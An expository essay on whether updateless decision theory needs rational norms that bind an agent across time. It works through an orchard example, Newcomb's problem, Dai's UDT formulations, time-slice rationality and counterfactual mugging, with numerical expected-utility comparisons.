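# Does updateless decision theory need rational norms that bind an agent across time?

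## Policies chosen in advance and norms that span time

Updateless decision theory is a family of theories of rational choice on which an agent should follow the policy that looked best, or would have looked best, before it received its present evidence. A policy assigns an act to each situation the agent might observe. Wei Dai proposed the first such theory in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. His proposal bears on a philosophical dispute about rationality and time. Some philosophers hold that a rational person's beliefs, plans and acts at different times have to fit together. Others hold that rationality concerns only how the person is at each moment, so an agent who defers to an earlier standpoint needs a present reason to do so.

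Ana and Ben own orchards on opposite slopes. This spring a frost will ruin the fruit on one slope and spare the other, but in March nobody can tell which. Ana plans to give Ben part of her crop if the frost spares her trees. Ben, who is a very good judge of people, then spends an evening with her. He would help her in the opposite case only if he came away convinced that she would help him. In May the frost hits Ben's slope. He is about to move abroad, they signed nothing, and nobody else knows of the plan. Ana would get no warm feeling from giving and no guilt from keeping the fruit. The plan was the best one available in March, but she now knows which slope froze, and giving fruit away can only leave her with less. What could make it rational for her to keep to the plan?

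Ana wants in May exactly what she wanted in March, and only her evidence has changed, so her problem is not temptation. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, discuss Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he predicts that the sirens' song will change what he wants. This is an example of binding, an act available now that irrevocably settles what one will do later. Ana has no way to bind herself.

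### Expected utility, updating and the prior

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility: the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities have to be those that hold if one takes the option. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. The student has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. The right sum is

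EU(study) = P(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × U(study and fail).

In the orchard example, a full crop is worth 100 to Ana, or 80 after the gift, and a ruined crop is worth 0, or 50 with Ben's help. In March each slope has a one-half probability of freezing, and Ben will not misjudge her. The policy of giving if spared has an expected utility of ½ × 80 + ½ × 50 = 65, while the policy of keeping everything has ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. Giving if spared is therefore ex ante optimal, meaning best as judged before the evidence arrives.

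Updating means replacing one's probabilities with those conditional on what one has learned. When Ana updates in May, the probability that the frost hit Ben's slope goes to 1, the branch in which Ben helps her gets no weight, and keeping the fruit beats giving it by 100 to 80. Her March probabilities are her prior, which she uses to rank policies before taking the present evidence into account. An updateless agent keeps using the prior and gives Ben the fruit. Most decision theorists would tell Ana to choose by her updated probabilities, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* draws the contrast in those terms. An agent who chooses by updated probabilities lacks dynamic consistency in cases like this one, because the act she judges best when the time comes differs from the plan she judged best beforehand.

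Evaluating whole policies instead of single acts does not by itself account for the difference. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes that selecting a policy while still conditioning on one's observations does not have the desired effect, and Ana's figures show this. Suppose she compares policies in May using her May probabilities. She then gives no weight to what a policy prescribes for the branch where her own trees froze, so she is again comparing 80 with 100. Ranking policies makes a difference only if her probabilities leave out the news about the frost.

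### Causal and evidential ranking

The phrase "pass if study" in the formula above can be read in two ways. In evidential decision theory, it is an ordinary conditional probability, so an act gets credit for any outcome it is evidence of. In causal decision theory, an act gets credit only for outcomes it would cause. The two readings agree in the student's case.

They give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and expected value is calculated with probabilities conditional on the agent's choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. A causal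 reasoner argues that the contents are already settled, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are.

This disagreement is separate from the one about updating. If the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, evidential reasoners take both, as causal reasoners do, because once they have updated on what they see, their choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Agents of either kind therefore almost always find the normally opaque box empty. An updateless agent could still leave the $1,000 behind, because it ranks policies as if it did not know the contents.

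The ranking made beforehand can be causal or evidential. Ana's March figures work on either reading, because her plan came before Ben's visit and shaped his opinion of her. Suppose instead that Ben made up his mind about her years ago. Forming a plan in March would then do nothing to secure his help, and a causal reasoner would favour keeping the fruit even before the frost. An evidential reasoner who took the plan as a sign of the character Ben had seen would still favour giving. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes a more extreme version, a Newcomb problem in which the prediction is based on the agent's genes. Committing to one box at any time after birth has no causal effect on the prediction, though one could in principle imagine the agent intervening on its own genes from a standpoint before birth. So for a causal reasoner, "best beforehand"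 has no definite meaning unless the time is specified, which complicates any attempt to justify an act by what an earlier self would have wanted.

### Norms at a time and norms across times

If Ana ought to keep to her plan, that requirement could be synchronic or diachronic. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, calls a requirement synchronic if it concerns how things ought to be at a time and diachronic if it concerns how they ought to be across time. The dispute is over irreducibly diachronic requirements, which a person can break without breaking any synchronic one, and "diachronic norm" will always mean a requirement of that kind. Doody's opening example is someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. Each trade may have suited her preferences at the time, but she ends up with the banana she started with and ten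 cents less, and she certainly seems to have acted irrationally.

A small change in wording can move a norm from one class to the other. Doody points out that "follow through on the plans you made yesterday" is diachronic, while "follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday" need not be, since it refers only to the agent's present beliefs. If Ana had forgotten all about March, only the first norm would apply to her.

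The standard example of a diachronic norm comes from the theory of belief. If P0 gives a person's credences (her degrees of belief) before she learns E and nothing stronger, and P1 gives them afterwards, then conditionalization requires that for every proposition H

P1(H) = P0(H | E).

Updating, understood as a requirement of rationality, constrains how an agent's states at two times relate, even though each state could be faultless on its own.

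The best-known defence of the norm is David Lewis's betting argument. Brian Hedden gives an example in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). An agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.75 in H given E, but if she learns E, her credence in H will be only 0.65. Before she learns whether E is true, a bookie pays her one cent to accept two bets. The first pays $25 if E and H are both true, costs $75 if E is true and H is false, and is void if E is false. The second pays $5 if E is true and costs $5 if it is false. If E turns out to be true, he pays her another cent to accept a third bet, which costs $35 if H is true and pays $65 if it is false. She considers each bet fair when he offers it, but she loses $5 on the bets whatever happens and gets only one or two cents in return.

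### Time-slice rationality

Hedden is not moved by this argument. Two people with different opinions can act in ways that leave both worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma, without either of them being irrational. The betting argument works only on the assumption that the same cannot happen between two moments of one person, and he rejects that assumption. In his view the relation between two time-slices of a person (the person as she is at one moment and as she is at another) does not differ in any important way, for purposes of rational evaluation, from the relation between two people. He commits himself to a pair of principles:

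- Synchronicity: the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on your attitudes at other times.
- Impartiality: when it comes to what attitudes you ought to have, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The word "directly" in Synchronicity allows the past to matter through its effects on the present. If Ana remembers her plan in May, the memory is part of her present state and can affect what she should think.

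Hedden gives two reasons for the view. The first comes from puzzle cases about personal identity, such as a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Conditionalization applies to the Los Angeles duplicate only if she is the same person as the traveller, yet it seems we can work out what she should believe from her evidence, without first settling whether she is. The second reason is a mild internalism, on which being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective on the world, which consists of one's present mental states. For example, a person who has forgotten what she ate for breakfast should not stay certain of it merely because she once was.

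Sarah Moss, also writing in 2015, states the position differently. She holds that what is rational for an agent at a time depends only on the agent's mental states at that time, and that all other facts about rationality derive from facts of this kind. Whether someone is rational over a whole year, for example, depends on how rational she was at each moment. Hedden's paper is confined to belief, but Moss intends her claim to cover acts as well, so it applies to Ana's question about what to do.

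A norm can violate Synchronicity or Impartiality without violating the other. Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection requires a person's current credence in H, on the supposition that she will later have credence n in H, to be n. Reflection is synchronic, since it concerns her current beliefs about her later credences rather than those credences themselves. But it violates Impartiality, because it requires her to defer to her future self and not to a better-informed stranger. Conditionalization violates Synchronicity but not the letter of Impartiality, since it concerns her actual past credences rather than her beliefs about them.

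Hedden argues that any body of total evidence supports exactly one state of belief, so a person's beliefs should not change arbitrarily from hour to hour. In the simplest version of his view, there is a single rational prior P such that a person with total evidence E should have credence P(H | E) in each H. This prior, called an ur-prior, gives the probabilities an agent ought to have with no evidence and encodes the standards for weighing evidence. Someone who meets the requirement at every moment, and whose evidence only grows, will change her beliefs exactly as conditionalization demands, even though no norm links one moment to the next. Philosophers still disagree about whether a synchronic norm can fully replace diachronic conditionalization. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts fail and sketches a new one.

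### Three tests for updateless choice

Three questions about an agent who acts as Ana planned to are easy to confuse. The first is whether the case for updateless choice presupposes a diachronic norm, so that the full argument for giving Ben the fruit needs a premise that Ana in May must fit with Ana in March. The second is whether updateless choice conflicts with Synchronicity, extended from attitudes to acts, by making what she ought to do in May depend directly on what she thought or intended in March. The third is whether it conflicts with Impartiality by giving her own March outlook an authority that she would deny to anyone else's.

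Reflection is a precedent for mixed answers because it shows that a synchronic principle can be defended with a diachronic premise. It is compatible with Synchronicity but not with Impartiality. Van Fraassen supported it with the same kind of betting argument as the one for conditionalization. This kind of argument assumes that a person's choices at different times must not together guarantee a loss.

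If Ana ought to give because of the probabilities she held in March, that conflicts with Synchronicity. If she ought to give because she judges in May, by the standards she holds then, that the frost should not affect how she ranks policies, there is no conflict, though that judgement would need to be justified. If her plan binds her only because it was hers, and an identical plan drawn up for her by a neighbour would not, that conflicts with Impartiality. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* takes a strict view, on which an earlier self matters to what is rational now only as another agent with whom one might need to coordinate.

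The same three tests apply separately to the prior, the policy, the link between an agent's decisions, the present act and the values it serves, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for each. A defender of updateless choice gains little from the fact that many philosophers already accept one diachronic norm, conditionalization, because Ana reached the probabilities that favour keeping the fruit by conditionalizing on the frost.

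## How an updateless agent selects a policy and acts on it

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposes an approach that does without conditionalization and asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. Any program that runs S on X, or runs a different subroutine with the same outputs as S, will then get Y back. Dai treats the physical world as a program of this kind. Since the agent may not know which world it is in, it has a list of candidate programs. Its utility function ranks combinations of execution histories, which are complete records of how each program runs.

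When the agent receives X, it considers each output Y it could return and estimates how likely every combination of execution histories would be if S returned Y on X. Dai leaves this estimate to a "mathematical intuition" whose workings he does not specify, because he regards reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem. For each output, the agent then multiplies the probability of each combination by its utility and adds up the products. It returns the output with the highest total.

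Suppose Ana decides this way. She considers two programs, one for each slope the frost might hit, and gives each a weight of ½. Her input in May is "Ben's slope froze". In the program where this is true, her output determines how much fruit she has left. In the program where her own slope froze, Ben's help depends on what he expected her to do on receiving that same input, and he predicts this correctly. The sums are therefore the same as for her March policies, and giving comes out ahead by 65 to 50. Ana knows which slope froze, and so which of her outputs she is choosing, but she still includes the other program in the sum. Counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss problem that is Dai's first example, works the same way.

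The rule never sets a program's probability to zero. But as Dai notes, when the agent compares outputs, it can ignore programs that never run S on X and do not depend logically on the output, since they run the same way whichever Y it returns.

### From single outputs to whole policies

The 2009 rule picks one output at a time, and Dai had assumed that these outputs would together make up the best policy. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), he gave a case where they may not. Someone makes two copies of an agent and labels them 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Both get a prize if they choose differently, and neither does otherwise.

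Following the 2009 rule, copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on input 1. The result depends on what S returns on input 2, which copy 1 cannot decide because it chooses only the output for input 1. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, its own options have the same expected utility. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

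Dai's revision has the agent choose a complete policy first. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The expected utility of a policy f is the sum of M(f, E)U(E) over every combination E of execution histories, where M(f, E) is the probability that E would occur if the agent implemented f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). M incorporates the prior, although Dai also allows the utility function to include the weights of the different programs.

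With two labels and two options, there are four policies. Choosing A on 1 and B on 2 wins the prize, and so does the reverse. These two policies tie, but breaking the tie alphabetically now does no harm because it selects a whole policy. Both copies run the same calculation, which does not depend on the label, and then each looks up the entry for its own label in the same policy f*.

The 2009 rule can also keep an agent in a bad pattern that it has no reason to leave. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. Someone also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. Let p be the agent's probability that its simulated counterpart takes $10. The expected value of taking $10 is then 10p dollars, and that of taking $20 is 20(1 − p) dollars, so an agent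 following the 2009 rule takes $10 if p is above two-thirds. Its counterpart reasons the same way and also takes $10. Under the revised rule, the agent always takes $20.

*UDT1.01* (2024), which recapitulates this work, compares the agent's versions in different situations to players in a game who all have the same utility function. Such players can still end up with a combination of moves that none of them can improve on alone, even though a joint change would benefit them all. If the agent's versions updated, their interests would also diverge, because each would care only about its own branch.

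A defender of the 2009 rule could reply that a good enough mathematical intuition would solve the labelling problem. If copy 1 were confident that S returns B on input 2, and copy 2 were confident that S returns A on input 1, both would get the prize. But such an intuition already contains a coordinated policy, and the 2009 rule doesn't specify how the agent gets it.

Dai's revision coordinates what an agent does across its possible inputs, regardless of when it would receive each one. The problem that led him to it was not a later self departing from an earlier self's plan, because the two copies act at the same time and the two versions of the agent in the coin example never exist in the same branch.

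### When the best policy is to update

In many ordinary decisions, selecting a whole policy leads to the same acts as updating. Let x be an observation, s a state of the facts that the agent is unsure about, and P(x, s) the prior probability that s holds and the agent observes x. Suppose that the agent's policy has no influence on these probabilities, and that its utility after observing x depends only on s and on f(x), the act prescribed for x. Then

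EU(f) = Σₓ Σₛ P(x, s) × u(f(x), s).

Each observation contributes its own term to the sum, and that term depends on the policy only through f(x). The agent can therefore maximise the sum by choosing, for each x separately, the act a with the highest Σₛ P(x, s) × u(a, s). Updating on x replaces P(x, s) with P(s | x), which is P(x, s) divided by P(x). This divides every act's total by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. So at every observation with positive prior probability, the best policy prescribes the act an updating agent would choose.

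For example, a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 20% of people who do not. Treatment is worth 80 to the patient if she is ill and 90 if she is healthy. Going without is worth 0 if she is ill and 100 if she is healthy.

| Result (prior probability) | Contribution to EU if she treats | Contribution to EU if she does not | Updated EU of treating | Updated EU of not treating |
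|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (0.27) | 23.4 | 18.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Negative (0.73) | 65.6 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 98.6 |

Accepting treatment only after a positive result has an expected utility of 23.4 + 72 = 95.4, compared with 90 for never treating, 89 for always treating, and 83.6 for treating only after a negative result. An agent who waited for the result and updated would also accept treatment only if it was positive, as the last two columns show.

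Dai uses the example of an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. It is scored logarithmically, so stating the true probabilities does best on average. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian reaches these figures by updating, but Dai's agent can reach them by searching for the map from past draws to predictions that has the highest average score.

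When an agent has to act several times, the value of an early act may depend on later ones. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, observes that updating still suffices if the agent forgets nothing and only chance otherwise influences events. The agent can then start from the last choice and work backwards. This method can fail if the agent is forgetful, or if something in the world responds to what the agent would do in a situation, whether or not the agent has acted in it yet.

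### When the two methods disagree

Ben responds to Ana in this way. If b is the news that his slope froze, her expected utility is

EU(f) = ½ × (her utility if Ben's slope freezes, given f(b)) + ½ × (her utility if her own slope freezes, given f(b)).

The act prescribed for b appears in both terms, so the sum no longer splits into a separate part for each observation. Giving costs her 20 in the first term and gains her 50 in the second. If she updates in May, she drops the second term and counts only the cost.

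The two methods disagree only if the dependence is strong enough. Suppose Ben judges her correctly with probability r, whichever policy she has. Giving then gains her 50 × (2r − 1) in the second term, which exceeds 20 only if r is above 0.7. If r is below 0.7, her best policy is to keep the fruit.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, uses two terms for such cases. A plan is rationally choosable if choosing it would be rational when the options are all the possible plans. It is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each choice point. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan be choosable if and only if it is implementable. The patient's best plan is both, but for an agent who updates, Ana's plan is choosable and not implementable.

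A policy can also change how likely an observation is. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who can predict what an artificial trading agent will do. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the researcher deploys the virus, the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher will deploy it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that sees the virus and updates will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million, so the researcher deploys the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never sees it. Refusing could still be the better policy if the researcher sometimes predicted wrongly. If the researcher deployed the virus against a refusing agent with probability e, and the damage were exactly $150 million, the agent would lose 150e million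 dollars on average, which is less than $100 million as long as e is below two-thirds.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents using policy selection outperform agents that condition on their observations whenever the two methods differ. They argue that a policy-selecting agent can always act as if it were conditioning, but not vice versa. In McAllister's notation, "do whatever is best by updated probabilities" is one of the candidate policies f, so its EU cannot exceed that of f*. Soares and Fallenstein also mention a similar procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

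This is correct, but the standard of performance is EU(f), the quantity that policy selection maximises. That is the right standard for someone who is constructing an agent, or binding herself, before the evidence arrives, and Soares and Fallenstein argue from that position. They assume that an agent does better to act as it would have precommitted to act. They also point out that an agent who updates may itself be willing to pay in advance for a way to commit to the policy, so such an agent accepts the standard at some time. But Ana is asking why she should apply it in May, when keeping the fruit has the higher expected utility by her updated probabilities, and she cannot answer that by calculating that giving has the higher EU(f).

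The comparison also depends on how M evaluates policies. In a variant of the blackmail case, the researcher predicts the agent from an old copy of its source code. Soares and Fallenstein find that an agent choosing among policies by their causal effects still pays, because no policy it adopts now can change the old copy.

### Ranking policies without a prior

A policy that was optimal in advance can look wrong after the agent sees the evidence, even if nobody is predicting the agent. Statisticians sometimes rank policies by criteria other than expected utility, such as minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given state of the world is how far it falls short, on average, of the best policy for that state. The minimax-regret policy has the smallest maximum regret across all states, so choosing it requires no prior.

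Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss an example from earlier work by Stoye. Suppose an old treatment succeeded for 55% of 1,000 patients and a new one succeeded for 99% of 100. Because 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50 is greater than 100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49, the minimax-regret policy prescribes the old treatment. To see how someone might defend this choice after seeing the data, Lim and Park update a least favourable prior, under which even the best policy has as much expected regret as possible. The minimax-regret policy maximises expected utility under any such prior. But they prove that every least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the gap between the two success rates having a particular size, about 0.023 in this example. The observed gap is 0.44, with a standard error below 0.02.

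The problem comes from taking a maximum over states, which, unlike a sum, does not split into one term per observation. The state that is worst for the policy as a whole can therefore still determine the choice after the data have made that state no longer credible. The example is extreme, since Lim and Park assume that a fair coin assigns each patient to a treatment, and a split of 1,000 to 100 would then practically never occur. But in their simulations of trials with 1,000 patients, there was also a non-negligible probability that the minimax-regret rule chose the old treatment while a conventional significance test favoured the new one, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

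Lim and Park count this against the rule chosen in advance. They propose criteria that account from the start for how the decision maker will evaluate the data afterwards. An updateless agent with, for instance, a uniform prior over the two success rates would not have this difficulty. It could work out the best act for each observation separately, so it would choose the new treatment, as an updating agent would. The two agents choose differently only where an act in one situation is connected with what happens in another. Still, the trial shows that "this was the best policy beforehand" does not always justify an act, and that the criterion used to rank the policies also needs a defence.

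### What the agent needs when it acts

The calculation of f* does not depend on the input, so the agent can do it in advance and store the result, or do it after receiving X. McAllister remarks that an agent that remembers f* need not do any more expected-utility calculations.

In the setting of *UDT1.01*, an agent that receives one of two observations at each step and chooses between two acts has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies over ten steps, a number with 308 digits. No real agent could compare them one by one, so the formula is better read as a definition of the best policy than as a practical method. The formula also demands a lot of the prior, because M has to specify how the world would respond to every policy. *UDT1.01* objects that this builds an enormous amount of information about the world into the problem from the start, without explaining where it came from.

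Memory matters more when policies tie. If each of the two labelled copies broke the tie by tossing its own coin, they would choose the same policy half the time. They would do better if they remembered a policy selected before they were copied, but a fixed rule for breaking ties would work equally well.

When there is a single best policy, as in the orchard, the agent only needs to have a prior, find the policy that does best under it, and look up what that policy says to do. In May, Ana has to be able to reason from probabilities that leave out the frost, even though she knows about it. She uses them to compare policies, then finds the entry for "Ben's slope froze" in the best one. The formula doesn't guarantee that the prior she uses in May is the one she had in March, or even that it represents her own standpoint. In a comment below *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant suggests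 that an AI could return whatever its creator would have entered for input X in a giant table of optimal outputs.

Ana also does not need to have made a plan. She would still calculate that she should give Ben the fruit if she had forgotten March, if she had never thought about frost until the morning after it, or even if she remembered deciding in March to keep everything. This distinguishes the procedure from resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because she adopted it.

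## Counterfactual mugging and what its variants test

Ana made a plan in March, so anyone who feels that she should give Ben the fruit may only be responding to the plan. The standard test case for updateless choice involves no plan. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines that a predictor called Omega tells you it has just tossed a fair coin, and asks you for $100 because the coin landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega never lies, and it can work out what you would do in situations that never occur. You had not heard of the game before Omega told you the result.

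By the prior, the policy of paying on tails has an expected value of

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you update on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Like Ben, Omega does not have to be perfect for the two evaluations to disagree. With these stakes, it only has to predict you correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. The deal is unique, so paying cannot earn you anything from Omega later. The coin is deterministic, so even if quantum physics produces many worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them and hardly any other version of you collects the prize. We also assume that you are sure you are not a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, and that you do not care, for its own sake, about what would have happened on heads.

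According to LessWrong's page on the problem, updateless agents pay, but agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. If asked before the toss, the agents who refuse would have seen the value of agreeing to pay, so LessWrong classes both causal and evidential decision theory as dynamically inconsistent here.

The figure of $4,950 depends on an unusual prior that assumes Omega and its offer but not the result of the toss. A comment below Nesov's post introduces a rival predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the probability that you meet No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. A strictly updateless agent must still account for No-mega after meeting Omega, whereas an agent who updates can ignore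 it. Defenders of paying can reply that the problem stipulates Omega, but then the calculation uses a prior you never held, because you never knew the rules of the game without also knowing how the coin had landed.

### Removing the other reasons for paying

Someone might think you should pay for reasons other than the updateless rule. You might have committed to paying before the toss, or it might matter that you would have committed if given the chance. Paying might also benefit you later. Four versions of the case separate these reasons.

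| Version | Actual commitment | Hypothetical commitment | Future gain | Updateless rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) You could bind yourself before the toss, and did | Pay | Pay | Pay, to avoid a penalty | Pay |
| (b) You existed before the toss but never considered the case | No reason to pay, unless a general commitment covers it | Pay | No reason to pay | Pay |
| (c) Someone created you after the toss | No reason to pay | Pay, but only on behalf of a self that never existed | No reason to pay | Pay, if the prior leaves out the toss |
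| (d) Omega will repeat the game | No reason to pay | Pay | Pay, if refusing now would cost you later | Pay |

Version (a) is uncontroversial. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega. Before the toss, signing raises your expected winnings from nothing to $4,950. After tails, you lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so you pay even if you update. According to LessWrong, the dispute is only about what to do if you did not commit yourself. Failing to sign the contract before the toss, when you could have, may have been a mistake, but it does not change what paying would bring you now.

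In version (d), an agent who cares only about future gains may also have reason to pay. Suppose that after each round Omega returns for another with probability c. Suppose also that paying today ensures that you will always pay in future and that Omega will expect this, while refusing today ensures that you will never pay and that Omega will expect that. Paying today then brings you an average of 4,950 × c/(1 − c) dollars in later rounds, which is more than $100 if c is above about 2%. But you might do better by keeping the $100 today and paying from tomorrow. Future gains give you a reason to pay today only if Omega bases its predictions on your past choices, or if refusing once would make it harder for you to start paying later.

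Repetition influences people's intuitions about the one-off case. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier proposed a related decision theory, has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such requests. A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make the case more realistic. In this version, a company selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize calls at your house when only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. The ticket loses, and Bob asks you for his $100. One reader agreed that you owe him the money, but others replied that you have a long-term relationship with Bob and want to encourage him to do similar things again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have given you the winnings only if you were someone who would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

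In version (b), which is Nesov's own, you made no contract or plan, and you did not commit yourself, although you would have been glad to. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes that people can turn this hypothetical commitment into an actual one by committing now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who did this before the toss has a commitment that covers Omega's request, even if they had never thought about Omega. Without that earlier commitment, a person needs another reason to pay.

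Evaluating dispositions instead of acts does not supply one, just as it did not help Ana to compare whole policies by her May probabilities. The same essay objects to such theories on the grounds that, if the coin is deterministic, heads could never have happened, so an agent who has updated on tails gives heads no weight.

### An agent with no earlier standpoint

In a strict version of (c), an engineer switches on a new agent an hour after the toss. If the coin had landed heads, she would have switched on the same agent, and Omega would have paid it $10,000 if Omega predicted that it would pay on tails. The agent knows from its first moment that the coin landed tails. If it learned the result later, it could commit itself first, and the case would become more like (a).

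This agent has never assigned a probability of one-half to heads. If its prior consists of the probabilities it started with, heads gets no weight in the ranking of policies, and the updateless rule recommends keeping the money. The rule recommends paying only if the prior is something else, such as the ur-prior or the probabilities the agent's engineer had before the toss. Dai's formula doesn't specify which prior to use, so the entry for (c) in the table depends on that choice.

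People can be in a similar position. In a version discussed on LessWrong, the toss took place a million years ago, and on heads Omega would have made the sky green. Everyone who has ever lived has seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have gained by committing to pay. One contributor argued in 2010 that this was a reason not to pay, but later changed their mind and favoured paying.

If paying is rational for the new agent, the reason cannot be the authority of an actual earlier self, because no earlier self was ignorant of the result. Whatever does make paying rational would also apply in version (b). Your past self might give you a second reason to pay there, but the case for paying would not need it.

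Someone who finds it absurd for the new agent to give away $100 can instead conclude that the updateless rule is false. Version (c) shows only that a defender who wants the rule to apply there must justify it without appealing to an earlier self. It does not settle whether to accept or reject the rule.

A more selective view is that you should pay in (b) but the new agent should refuse. This is consistent, but it makes what an agent should do depend on when it came into existence. Suppose one agent slept through the toss and an engineer built the other afterwards with the same apparent memories, so that they are in exactly the same mental state when Omega asks for the $100. On Moss's version of time-slice rationality, either both should pay or both should refuse. Anyone who thinks that only the sleeper should pay appeals to a diachronic norm. Under the updateless rule, both should do the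 same thing if they use the same prior.

### Why should you pay?

In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why someone in Nesov's position should pay. He was inclined to think you should, but he found the usual reasons inadequate. Someone who refuses can accept that they would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but say that this is irrelevant because it landed tails.

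Leong also did not think it enough that you would have committed yourself if you had known about the game. You did not know about it, so you need a reason to act as though you had. He contrasted this with Newcomb's problem, where you want to be an agent who was already going to take one box, and you find out that you were by taking one box. In counterfactual mugging, once you know that the coin landed tails, you want to be an agent who was not committed to paying, and if you refuse, you learn that you were not.

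This also undermines a popular argument from the comments on Nesov's post. According to that argument, you should want to be the sort of person who pays on tails because heads and tails were equally likely, and being that sort of person means paying when tails comes up. Another commenter objected that the two results are no longer equally likely when Omega asks for the money. The argument shows what it would have been good to want before the toss, but not that you should still want it afterwards.

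Leong also considered the argument that you should pay even if there is only a 1-in-50 chance that your reasons for refusing are mistaken. If paying is worth $4,950 when they are mistaken and −$100 when they are sound, its expected gain is $99 and its expected loss is $98. This might be sensible advice for someone who actually meets Omega, but it assumes that the theories for and against paying measure value on the same scale, and it doesn't explain why paying would be right.

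*Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?* compares paying Omega to buying a lottery ticket after the draw. A ticket with a positive expected value is worth buying before the draw, but not after you learn that it has lost. A reply objected that the comparison leaves out the predictor, and that with a predictor there is no distinction between deciding beforehand and deciding later. The first half of the reply is correct. In an ordinary lottery, your winnings don't depend on whether you would buy a losing ticket after the draw, so buying losing tickets is a bad policy even by the prior, and an updateless agent would not do it either. But the second half goes too far, because you still know more when you decide later, and whether that should affect your choice is the point in dispute.

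The most developed answer to Leong appealed to the purpose of decision theory. On this view, we think about decisions in the abstract to guide later decisions. When we do this, we have not yet learned how the coin landed, and we can see that agents who pay do better on average, which counts against any way of deciding that would have us refuse. A causal or evidential reasoner who asks which future acts would be best by her present probabilities will favour updateless choice. If she instead asks which acts will seem best when the time comes, her present theory will recommend itself, as any theory would.

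Leong accepted the point for future games, but he was asking about a game you already face and had no chance to think about ahead of time. He also thought the argument was circular, because paying does better on average only if the average includes heads, and the argument was supposed to show that heads should count. The other participant replied that leaving heads out also begs the question. Both are right, since neither argument can persuade someone who rejects its basis for choice, which is the prior in one case and updating on tails in the other.

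The same participant conceded that you could reasonably refuse one mugging, or any finite number of them, as long as you did not go on refusing forever. This fits the argument's starting point, in which someone who reflects on Omega today can endorse paying in future games and perhaps carry that attitude into them. The newly built agent knows the result from its first moment, so it never has a chance to reflect before learning it. It could reach the same conclusion by setting aside what it knows about the toss, but the argument contains no reason for it to do so.

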